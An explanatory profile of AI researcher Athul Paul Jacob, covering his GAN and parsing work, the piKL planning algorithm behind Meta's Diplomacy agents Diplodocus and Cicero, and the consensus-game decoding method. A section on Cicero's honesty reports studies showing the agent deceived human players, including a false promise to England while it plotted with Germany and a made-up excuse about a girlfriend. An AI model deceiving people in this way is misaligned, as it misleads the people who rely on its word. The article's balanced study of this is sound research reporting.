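# Athul Paul Jacob: a career from Mila and Meta's Diplomacy team to MIT and Percepta

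## Who is Athul Paul Jacob, and what did the early work in Montreal achieve?

Athul Paul Jacob is an artificial intelligence researcher who works on agents that plan well while behaving roughly as people do. Jacob studied at the University of Waterloo in Canada, did early research in Montreal, helped build Meta's agents for the board game Diplomacy, and then took a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *Athul Jacob*, a profile on the website of the investment firm General Catalyst, Jacob is now co-founder and Chief AI Officer of Percepta, one of the firm's companies.

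| Years | Place | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Mila, the Montreal AI institute | Visiting student researcher under Yoshua Bengio |
| Fall 2017, winter 2018 | Microsoft Research | Research intern with Alessandro Sordoni and Adam Trischler |
| 2018, 2020, 2021 | Facebook AI Research (now part of Meta) | Research intern; mentors Noam Brown, Kyunghyun Cho and Mike Lewis |
| 2019 | University of Waterloo | Bachelor's degree in computer science, combinatorics and optimization; adviser Pascal Poupart |
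| 2022, 2024 | MIT | Master's degree, then doctorate, with Jacob Andreas |
| Now | Percepta | Co-founder and Chief AI Officer |

Most of the dates before 2024 come from a 2024 version of Jacob's homepage, *Athul Paul Jacob*, which survives as a copy on an unrelated site, so they need some checking. Other sources support the outline. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2016) lists Jacob, its third author, at both Mila and Waterloo, and Mila's directory page, *Athul Paul Jacob*, lists him among the institute's alumni. *Straight to the Tree* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) notes that Jacob did that work at Microsoft Research in Montreal. General Catalyst's profile also lists the Waterloo degree and the MIT doctorate, and a news article from MIT EECS, *Reasoning and reliability in AI*, gives his name with "SM '22", MIT's shorthand for a 2022 master's degree.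 The exact internship years, the 2019 graduation date and Poupart's role as adviser come only from the homepage.

### Some vocabulary

Jacob's later work relies on a few ideas that rock-paper-scissors can illustrate. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent may take in a situation. For example, a policy might be to throw rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Imitation learning means training a policy to predict what people did in recorded examples. If people in a large log of games threw rock 40% of the time, a policy trained on that log would do about the same. An opponent who noticed this could always throw paper, winning 40% of the rounds and losing only 30%.

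Self-play trains an agent by having it play against copies of itself, so it needs no records of human games. In rock-paper-scissors, each copy learns to exploit the other's habits, and with a suitable learning rule their average play settles at one third for each throw. Those policies form an equilibrium, which means no player gains by changing only their own policy.

The last idea is a way of saying how different two policies are. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero when they are the same. For distributions p and q over the same actions, the formula is

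KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions a. With natural logarithms, the 40-30-30 policy sits only about 0.01 away from the even one, while a policy of always throwing rock sits 1.10 away. The order of the two matters. Measured from the even policy to the always-rock policy, the divergence is infinite, because the even policy sometimes throws paper and the other one never does.

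Imitation produces a policy that resembles human play but may play badly, while self-play can produce a strong policy that doesn't necessarily play like a person. Jacob took up this tension later, at Meta. His Montreal work already included two ingredients of that research, a game between two learning systems and a KL divergence to minimize.

### Adversarial networks and the trouble with text

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks with opposed training goals. Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014. The generator turns random noise into a sample, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator takes in real samples and generated ones and gives each a score D between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the sample is real. The two networks pull in opposite directions on the quantity

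E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average, x is a real sample, z is the noise and G(z) is what the generator makes of it. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. This is a two-player game, and it has an equilibrium. When generated samples have exactly the same distribution as real ones, the discriminator can do no better than to score everything 0.5.

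In practice, GANs often get stuck well short of that point. Che and colleagues worked on one common failure, in which the generator produces a few kinds of sample and misses the rest. They added a network that maps real samples back to noise, and penalized the generator for failing to rebuild the samples from that noise. This penalty provides a training signal near the kinds the generator has been missing.

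Text poses a more basic problem. GAN training relies on backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each of a network's parameters would change the final score. This works for pictures because making a pixel slightly brighter changes D's output slightly. But a text generator has to pick a letter at some point, and a tiny change in its parameters will almost always leave that choice the same. The score then doesn't change, so the derivative is zero and the generator has nothing to learn from. The same is true of any discrete data, meaning data made of separate symbols with nothing in between.

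Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues (2018) got around this in *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* by deriving a reward from the discriminator's score, which avoided differentiating through the choice of letter. R Devon Hjelm and Jacob are joint first authors, with Jacob listed second, and their co-authors are Tong Che, Trischler, Cho and Bengio. The paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

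The method starts from a bit of algebra. Suppose the discriminator is as good as a discriminator can be. Then D equals p/(p + q), where p is the probability of a given sample in the real data and q is its probability under the generator. It follows that

D / (1 − D) = p / q.

The score shows how many times more common the sample is in reality than in the generator's output. If that ratio is 4, the generator should produce the sample four times as often.

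In each round of training, the generator turns a piece of noise into probabilities over possible outputs (in the vocabulary above, a policy whose actions are letters or pixel values). The procedure draws several samples from those probabilities, has the discriminator score each one, and converts each score D into the weight D/(1 − D). It divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1, then adjusts the generator to make each sample more probable in proportion to its normalized weight. The procedure also updates the discriminator in each round.

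If three samples score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their weights are 0.25, 1 and 4. Dividing by the total of 5.25 gives normalized weights of about 5%, 19% and 76%. The third sample gets sixteen times the weight of the first, although its score is only four times as high. If all three scored 0.5, their weights would be equal, their effects on the generator would cancel out on average, and the generator would not change. The method is named after the discriminator's boundary between real and fake, which is a score of 0.5.

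Each update reduces the KL divergence from the reweighted samples to the generator's own distribution, but the method assumes an ideal discriminator. Hjelm and colleagues acknowledge that with an imperfect one, the weights can give a biased picture of the real data. They point out that other GANs have the same problem, since their convergence proofs also hold only at or near the ideal.

### What the experiments found

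The first test was labeling small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories and known correct labels. The "generator" picks a label for a photograph, and the discriminator scores the photograph and label together. An ordinary classifier, trained directly on the correct labels, got 26.6% of the test photographs wrong. The boundary-seeking versions got between 26.0% and 28.1% wrong, depending on which measure of difference the discriminator estimated. Hjelm and colleagues also tried the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so that the three samples above would receive rewards of about −1.39, 0 and 1.39 before any baseline correction. This did slightly worse in four of five comparisons.

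The rival method was the Wasserstein GAN, a popular method for stable training that uses another measure of the difference between distributions. It got 72.3% wrong after three times as many passes through the data, and a newer variant failed to train on this task at all. These results call for some caution because Hjelm and colleagues ran the competing method themselves, though they did tune several of its settings separately.

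The newer variant did work on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, so the comparison there is fairer. Hjelm and colleagues trained new discriminators to measure how far each model's samples were from real digits. On the Wasserstein distance, the measure the newer variant is based on, that variant scored 0.87 and two boundary-seeking models scored 0.40 and 0.45 (lower is better). However, the samples looked equally good.

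Hjelm and colleagues also trained the generator on text from the One Billion Word corpus, one character at a time. It produced strings of 32 characters, such as "College is out in contesting rev". According to Microsoft Research's *Boundary-seeking GANs*, a blog post about the project, the model learned to spell and separate most words correctly and picked up some basic grammar. Hjelm and colleagues acknowledged that recurrent networks, the usual language models of the day, wrote better. But they knew of no earlier GAN that had learned to write anything sensible from scratch without pretraining, an extra supervised objective or some continuous stand-in for letters. That seems a fair description of a real but modest advance.

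Boundary-seeking GANs did not change how machines generate text, and GANs in general never became a common method for it. The large language models that came to dominate the field are first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text. This method descends from the approach that already outperformed boundary-seeking GANs in 2018.

The method also has a version for ordinary images, where backpropagation works. The generator aims for the 0.5 boundary instead of the highest score it can get, as a standard generator does. This made training more robust when Hjelm and colleagues deliberately unbalanced it by giving the generator five updates for each discriminator update. They were more reserved about image quality, since they could get similar faces without the boundary-seeking objective as long as they kept a penalty on discriminators whose scores change too steeply.

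### Cutting sentences into trees

Jacob's other line of work in Montreal was on constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into phrases, and those phrases into smaller phrases, until only single words remain. Many neural parsers of the time built a tree of these phrases through a sequence of decisions, each depending on the ones before. An early mistake could therefore lead to later ones, especially because the parser was trained only on correct sequences.

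Shen and colleagues' network predicts a number, the "syntactic distance", for each gap between neighboring words, and it predicts all of them at once rather than in sequence. A simple procedure then splits the sentence at the gap with the largest number and splits each piece the same way until only single words remain.

Take the sentence "She reads old books." and count the full stop as a fifth word. Suppose the network predicts these distances for the four gaps:

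She **4** reads **2** old **1** books **3** .

The largest number is 4, so the first cut separates "She" from the rest. In what remains the largest is 3, and the full stop comes off. That leaves "reads old books", where the 2 splits the verb from "old books", and the last cut divides those two words. The result is the tree a grammarian would draw, with a subject, a verb phrase and an object inside the verb phrase. (The network also predicts a label for each piece. A special empty label marks pieces like "reads old books" plus the full stop, which aren't real phrases and arise only because each cut makes exactly two parts.)

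Only the order of the numbers matters, so distances of 90, 5, 0.1 and 12 would give the same tree. Shen and colleagues therefore trained the network only to rank the gaps correctly. When they trained it to match exact values instead, the English result dropped by 1.7 points.

With the ranking method, the parser reached an F1 score of 91.8 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed *Wall Street Journal* sentences. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. The result was competitive in 2018, though the best single model in the paper's comparison scored 92.5. On the Chinese Treebank the parser scored 86.5, a record for a single model at the time, just ahead of the next-best score of 86.1. Parsers built on large pretrained language models have since passed both figures.

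The parser was also fast. It handled 111 sentences a second, against 75 to 90 for recent competitors, although Shen and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair because the hardware differed. The slowest competitor, at 75.5, was a parser by Mitchell Stern, Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein. Andreas later supervised Jacob's doctorate.

Jacob was the third of six authors on the parsing paper, after Yikang Shen and Zhouhan Lin, who contributed equally, and before Sordoni, Aaron Courville and Bengio. The paper was an oral presentation at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics.

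Jacob was first author on a smaller project from the same summer, though he and Lin, the other lead author, decided the order of their names by a coin flip. *Learning Hierarchical Structures On-The-Fly with a Recurrent-Recursive Model for Sequences* (2018), a workshop paper with Sordoni and Bengio, presents a network that builds a tree while it is still reading a sequence. On arithmetic expressions longer than any in its training, the network got 50% right, compared with 41% for a plain recurrent network and 73% for a version that used the brackets to decide where to branch. The trees it built on its own did not match the expressions' actual structure.

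## What did Jacob contribute to Meta's Diplomacy agents?

Jacob's main contribution was piKL, a planning algorithm that searches for better moves than people usually find while staying close to how people play. Meta's researchers built it into two agents for the board game Diplomacy: Diplodocus, which plays without talking, and Cicero, which negotiates in English. Jacob worked on them with Noam Brown, David Wu, Adam Lerer, Anton Bakhtin, Mike Lewis and others.

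### The game, and the trouble with self-play

Diplomacy is set in Europe in 1901. Seven players each control a power, such as France or Turkey, and compete for 34 supply centers. A player who holds 18 wins outright. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. One unit usually can't push out another without support from a second unit, which may belong to a different player, so players need one another's help to get far. In full-press Diplomacy, players talk in private before each turn and may promise anything, but their promises aren't binding. In no-press Diplomacy, they can only guess at one another's intentions from the moves.

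Most games end without an outright winner. A common scoring system then divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of supply centers, so three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centers would get 61%, 24% and 15%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%, which is the baseline for the scores below.

In games like chess and Go, where two players have exactly opposed interests, an equilibrium policy learned through self-play will not lose on average in a balanced game, whoever the opponent is. Self-play has no such guarantee in Diplomacy, because success depends on cooperation and there are many workable ways to cooperate. Copies of one agent can settle on a convention that no person uses. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) compare this to a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow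 human custom about who goes first even if it has worked out a different solution by itself.

Meta's researchers had already run into this problem. In 2021 Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. When Jacob and colleagues used DORA to predict the orders people gave their units, its top guess was right only 29.1% of the time.

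Imitation learning has the opposite weakness. The Maia chess models imitate online players at particular ratings. The strongest of them plays worse than the people it imitates, except in the fastest games. It has learned which moves people tend to make, but it doesn't calculate ahead as they do.

### How piKL works

piKL starts from an imitation policy τ, called the anchor policy. It assumes that each player chooses a policy π to maximize

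expected value − λ KL(π‖τ).

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human habits. A large λ keeps the player close to the anchor, and a small one lets the player give more weight to value.

Suppose that the other players' moves are fixed, so there is only one player to solve for. Moving a little probability from one action to another helps until v(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) is the same for every action, where v(a) is the action's value. Solving for π gives

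π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(v(a)/λ).

The formula multiplies the probability that a human would take each action by a factor that increases with the action's value, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

If people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the moves have values of 0 and 1 respectively, then at λ = 1 the better move gets a weight of 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 against 0.8 for the other, or a probability of about 40%. At λ = 5 its probability is only about 23%, close to the 20% rate at which people choose it, and at λ = 0.5 it is 65%. A move that people never make has a probability of zero, however good it is.

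With several players, each one's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL works in rounds. In each round, it calculates each action's expected reward against the other players' predicted policies, applies the formula, and averages the result into its running prediction. The process converges toward an equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. Jacob and colleagues also proved that, in the long run, the KL divergence of a player's policy from the anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ.

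### Chess, Go and no-press Diplomacy

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used the standard method, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on promising ones. They did not need a new algorithm because this search, when guided by an imitation policy, already behaves much like one with a KL penalty. They ran it on top of existing imitation models and counted how often its first choice matched the human move.

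| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Best search setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains are small, and each is the best result from five settings, but earlier work in chess had found that search made predictions worse. With some of these settings, search improved predictions and the agents also won more than 90% of games against the imitation model. The gain in chess was largest for the stronger players, which fits the idea that they plan more. Jacob and colleagues did not test the agents against people.

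Ordinary tree search doesn't work in Diplomacy because players move simultaneously, so the agent used piKL instead. It considered up to 30 likely actions for each player, looked one turn ahead, and used a neural network to estimate the value of the resulting positions. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy.

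With λ = 0.001, piKL beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy, so a mild penalty seemed to improve play. The evidence for that is weaker in a mixed pool of eight agents, where piKL averaged 32.9% and the best search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The imitation policy averaged 7.9%. In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, piKL did not clearly predict people's moves better than imitation alone.

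### DiL-piKL and Diplodocus

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally willing to depart from habit. DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL) instead draws a λ at random from a range of values for each player in each round of the calculation. This models a mix of players, some who mostly imitate and others who mostly optimize.

This matters most for blunders. Suppose people choose two moves equally often, but one is worth 5 points less. A player with λ = 1 makes the worse move only 0.7% of the time. If half the players have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 5, players make it about 13% of the time on average. An agent that plans for this mixture will be better prepared for other players' mistakes.

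Diplodocus predicts other players' moves with values of λ spread from 0.0001 to 0.1, but normally chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. It therefore predicts that others will play like humans, while its own play stays close to a best response. Bakhtin and colleagues used higher values for the first turn, which made the agent's openings more varied and more like people's.

They trained Diplodocus by self-play, with DiL-piKL choosing every move. The anchor policy never changed, so the copies of the agent could not develop private conventions. One network learned to propose the moves that DiL-piKL chose, and a value network learned to predict how well each position would turn out for competent, human-like players. The imitation policy would have been a poor guide to those outcomes because it blunders in positions that need accurate play.

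Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, two versions trained with different ranges of λ, played in a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which power it controlled. Two other agents, DORA and BRBot, also played for comparison. BRBot had learned to exploit opponents who always follow the imitation policy. The ranking uses Elo, a rating that accounts for opponents' strength, and covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

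| Agent | Rank | Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% |

The person in second place had an Elo of 162. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that, with margins of error this wide, the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus beats the best people, or even BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But both versions were well ahead of BRBot in games among agents alone, with 29% and 28% against 18%, and margins of error of only 1 point. Three experts also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a Diplodocus version as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

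The paper received an Outstanding Paper Honorable Mention at ICLR 2023, one step below the four main awards (Wang, 2023, *Announcing the ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients*).

Diplodocus stayed close to human play but could still be unconventional. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert on the Cicero team, recalls that it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval power in the early game. Zijlstra credits it with raising the standard of no-press play.

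### Where piKL sits inside Cicero

Cicero combines a language model that writes messages with a planner, built around piKL, that decides what to do. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) describes how the planner works. First, an imitation model uses the board and the conversations to predict what each player will do. These predictions are the anchor policies. piKL then shifts them toward actions that would serve each player's interests, and Cicero picks a strong response that is still reasonably probable under its own anchor policy.

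That planned action and the one Cicero is trying to get the player it is messaging to take form an "intent". The language model writes a message to match the intent, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message.

piKL protects Cicero from taking every message at face value. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement, gives the example of a player who thanks Cicero for agreeing to leave Paris when it has agreed to no such thing. In records of human games, messages like this appear only after real agreements, so an agent that relied on imitation might simply leave. With piKL, the message still affects the prediction, but so does the cost of giving up Paris.

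Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second. Players had five minutes for each negotiation, and Meta told the opponents only afterwards that they had played an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

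### Jacob's share of the work

According to the papers' author notes, Jacob was the primary researcher for the Diplomacy version of piKL. He, Wu and Gabriele Farina, then at Carnegie Mellon University, were equal first authors. Farina was the main formulator of the algorithm and did all the theory, Wu led the work on chess and Go, and Brown started the project. On the Diplodocus paper, Jacob was one of six equal first authors and worked mainly on DiL-piKL and experiments.

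The Cicero paper lists its 26 authors alphabetically. Jacob is among the 15 marked as equal contributors, the 19 who developed Cicero's algorithms, code and experiments, and the 15 who wrote the paper. The notes don't describe Jacob's part in more detail. They support calling Jacob a leading author of Cicero's planning method, but not the creator of Cicero.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked with, although lying is common in Diplomacy. They based each message on the move Cicero intended at the time. They also tried to exclude lies from the data used to teach Cicero which intents went with which messages. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, told Vice for *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie. Lewis made a stronger claim in public, saying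 that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab".

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another case, Cicero went silent for ten minutes because its servers were down, then told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

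Before this charge appeared, team members had said in a December 2022 Reddit discussion, under the account name MetaAI_Official, that Cicero sometimes changed its plans after making a promise but did not intentionally lie. Park and colleagues reply that a change of plans can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero plotted with Germany before making its promise to England.

That point is strong but not quite conclusive. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Cicero kept recalculating its plan, so the plan could in principle have changed between every pair of messages. The essay's author considers this an absurd standard of honesty. Some false promises may also have been errors. Experts found that about 7% of Cicero's unfiltered messages did not fit its plan, and in a separate test the filter for such contradictions caught only 65% of them. The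 main safeguard did not cover the girlfriend excuse, because intents include only moves on the board.

Much of the disagreement is about definitions, since England was misled either way. Lewis's claim was about intention, while Park and colleagues count as deception any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth. "Largely honest" may still fairly describe Cicero's average behavior, but the agent's design could not guarantee the promise that it would "never intentionally backstab."

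In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games between people and copies of Cicero to measure how often players broke commitments. They used software to compare what players said they would do with what they did. Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. These rates are rough because only about half the cases the software flagged were real, and the software could not detect false promises of alliance.

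People nonetheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. By the study's counts, about 5% of their own messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with 2% of their messages to one another. Unlike the players in Meta's league, they knew from the start that they would face an AI, and by the end of a game they could identify it fairly reliably.

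The study also casts doubt on how much Cicero's success depended on its diplomacy. When people suggested moves to other people, they succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people. Yet Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. That is a strong result even though its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, since they would have won about 14 games if they had played only as well as the people did.

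In another 180 games among copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let some copies communicate and kept the rest silent. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centers than sending random messages from old games, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch had already questioned how much the dialogue mattered. Jonathan May, a co-author of the 2024 study, concluded in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good mainly because it chooses its moves well. That would make planning, which Jacob worked on, the main source of its strength. But games among copies can't show how people would treat an ally that sends nonsensical messages.

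When the news agency AFP asked Meta about the deception claim, the company did not contest it. Meta called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the research in products (AFP, in the Taipei Times, 2024).

### Diplomacy after Cicero

Cicero needed a specialized planner and a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 Diplomacy games. By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full-press game without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that describes the board to them in text. Even a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish games, though larger models played best. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also used Diplomacy to test models such as GPT-4o and o1, and separately checked whether they could handle the moves without negotiation.

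Other researchers still train models for Diplomacy. *DipLLM* (2025) presents a language model fine-tuned for no-press play. It averaged 23.0% when it played one power against six copies of an opponent. The opponents included Cicero, but every agent played without equilibrium search, so Cicero did not use the piKL planning it normally does during a game.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) reuses Cicero's value function, which Meta trained through self-play with piKL, to detect lies in negotiations by flagging offers that look too good to be true.

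## What was the MIT doctorate about, and who supervised it?

Jacob's doctorate was about agents that have to make decisions and communicate among people, and Jacob Andreas supervised it. The thesis includes the Diplomacy research, which overlapped with Jacob's years at MIT, and then applies piKL to language. Its last part covers the consensus game, a method for choosing an answer when a language model's different ways of answering a question conflict.

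### Supervision and the thesis

MIT's library record of Jacob's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Building Strategic AI Agents for Human-centric Multi-agent Systems*, lists Andreas as the only adviser. Andreas's CV also lists Jacob as a doctoral student from 2019 to 2024 with no second adviser, although it lists one for several other students. Brown and Andreas co-advised Jacob's 2022 master's thesis, *Learning Effective and Human-like Policies for Strategic, Multi-Agent Games*.

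Jacob defended the thesis on August 13, 2024. According to the defense notice from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, the committee consisted of Farina, Constantinos Daskalakis and Roger Levy. Daskalakis works on game theory, and Levy studies how people process language. Farina, who had joined the MIT faculty by then, had worked with Jacob since piKL and co-wrote both of the papers that make up the last part of the thesis, but Farina isn't listed as a co-adviser in the official records.

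The first part of the thesis covers ways to model how people act and communicate, including piKL and a project on keeping an agent's language understandable. The second part describes Diplodocus and Cicero, two agents based on that work. The third part returns to language, with the consensus game and a model of how people infer unstated meaning.

The project on understandable language was *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), which Jacob wrote with Mike Lewis and Andreas. It concerns pairs of models that play a real-time strategy game together, one writing instructions in English and the other carrying them out. If the pair trains only to win, the words can drift from their usual meanings, so that "build a farm" might come to mean "attack". Self-play produced similar private conventions in Diplomacy. Training the pair on many tasks at once helps because a private meaning that works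 in one task will often fail in another. Jacob reports in his thesis that this training improved the pair's results in the game while preserving the words' meanings.

### The consensus game

A language model can answer a question in two ways. It can write an answer, or it can judge answers that someone else proposes. In principle the two should agree, because an answer that the model would write is one that it should also judge correct. They often don't. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Consensus Game*, compared the two methods on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found that they picked different answers between 38% and 69% of the time, depending on the questions and the model. (Shen is Yikang Shen, who had led the parsing project in Montreal. Farina and Andreas were the other authors.)

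They treated the problem as a game between two roles, both played by the same language model:

1. A coin flip decides whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer. Only the generator sees the result.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list.
3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses whether the coin called for a correct or an incorrect one.
4. Both score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

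Write π_G(y|v) for the probability that the generator picks answer y after the coin shows v, and π_D(v|y) for the probability that the discriminator guesses v after seeing y. The average score for both is then

½ Σ π_G(y|v) π_D(v|y),

where the sum runs over both results of the coin and all the answers. Blind guessing earns 0.5, and perfect coordination earns 1.

The generator and discriminator can coordinate on any answer, even a wrong one. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. If the generator picks "Nairobi" when told to be correct and "Honolulu" when told to be incorrect, and the discriminator judges "Nairobi" correct and "Honolulu" incorrect, they get a perfect score. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is an equilibrium even though the answer they agree on is wrong.

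Jacob and colleagues therefore penalized each role by λ times the KL divergence of its policy from its starting policy, which comes from the language model. This is the piKL objective used in Diplomacy, except that the anchor is the language model's probabilities instead of human play.

The generator's starting policy uses its probabilities under two prompts, one ending in "Answer:" for correct answers and the other in "Incorrect Answer:" for incorrect ones. Suppose the first prompt gives Honolulu 40% and Chicago 60%, and the second gives them 20% and 80%. Chicago leads both times, perhaps just because it is a common word, but Honolulu does relatively better under the first prompt. The method divides each answer's probability under the first prompt by its total under both, which gives 0.67 for Honolulu and 0.43 for Chicago. Rescaled to total 100%, these become 61% for Honolulu and 39% for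 Chicago. The method adjusts the discriminator's probabilities in a similar way.

### One question, step by step

The adjustment won't always settle the matter. Suppose that, after it, the generator still slightly prefers Chicago when it should be correct, while the discriminator clearly prefers Honolulu. piKL now goes through 5,000 rounds. In each one, both roles look at the average of the other's policies so far and update their own. Once the early rounds are over, the generator's rule is approximately

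π_G(y|v) ∝ start(y|v) exp( average π_D(v|y) / 2λ ),

and the discriminator's rule has the same form with the roles swapped. Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so an answer that the discriminator always reads as intended has its weight multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, compared with one that it never does. For this invented example, the calculation gives roughly these results:

| Probability that... | Start | After 5,000 rounds |
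|---|---|---|
| the generator picks Honolulu when it should be correct | 45% | 99% |
| the generator picks Honolulu when it should be incorrect | 50% | 1% |
| the discriminator judges Honolulu correct | 80% | over 99% |
| the discriminator judges Chicago correct | 30% | under 1% |

Equilibrium-ranking then sorts the answers by either the generator's final probability of picking each one when prompted for a correct answer or the discriminator's final probability of judging it correct. Here both put Honolulu first.

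The process settles on Honolulu because the discriminator's initial preference for it was stronger than the generator's initial preference for Chicago. With λ this low, the penalty would also allow an equilibrium in this example where both agree on Chicago.

The rounds don't require any more calls to the language model. With four possible answers, each round takes about 40 microseconds, so all 5,000 add about a fifth of a second per question.

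### How much it helped

The multiple-choice tests covered school and professional subjects (MMLU), grade-school science (ARC), reading comprehension from English exams (RACE) and 200 questions about which reply is more helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the results of ranking answers by the discriminator's final policy.

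| Test | Plain generator | Adjusted generator | Adjusted discriminator | Product of the two adjusted scores | Equilibrium-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 35.8 | 39.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.2 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| RACE-Middle | 57.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| RACE-High | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
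| HHH | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 71.5 |

Equilibrium-ranking beats the plain generator in every case, and by 10 points or more in three of them. It also works well when one role is much worse than the other, as on ARC-Easy. Across the tests and models, it tended to help more where the two roles had disagreed more often (correlation 0.64).

But the fourth column suggests that most of the improvement comes from adjusting the scores and combining the two roles, rather than from the game itself. Multiplying the two adjusted scores, with no search for an equilibrium, does nearly as well as the full method. On MMLU the search added 4.1 points for LLaMA-7B and 2.0 for the 13-billion-parameter version. On the other five tests it added about half a point on average across the two models. Jacob and colleagues write that the product "consistently underperforms" the full method, but it tied twice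 and was slightly ahead once.

On two tests, LLaMA-7B with equilibrium-ranking beat much larger models. It scored 58.3% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 56.0% for LLaMA-65B and 53.0% for Google's PaLM-540B. On RACE-High it scored 56.4%, compared with 51.6% and 49.1% for the same two models. They are roughly 9 and 77 times its size, but they used ordinary decoding. LLaMA-65B reached 59.7% on ARC-Challenge with contrastive decoding, another method that improves answers without further training. So the comparison shows how much of these models' ability ordinary decoding left unused, not that the small model had more knowledge than the large ones.

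On ARC-Easy, too, whether equilibrium-ranking beats plain LLaMA-7B depends on which baseline is used. Equilibrium-ranking scored 71.5%, while Meta's published score for the plain model was 72.8%. Jacob and colleagues got only 68.2% when they ran the plain model themselves, and they attribute such gaps to differences in implementation.

Equilibrium-ranking failed most clearly with LLaMA-13B on HHH, where it scored 61.1% and the adjusted discriminator alone scored 69.2%. Using different penalties for the two roles raised the result to 70.6%, so the standard setting doesn't suit every task.

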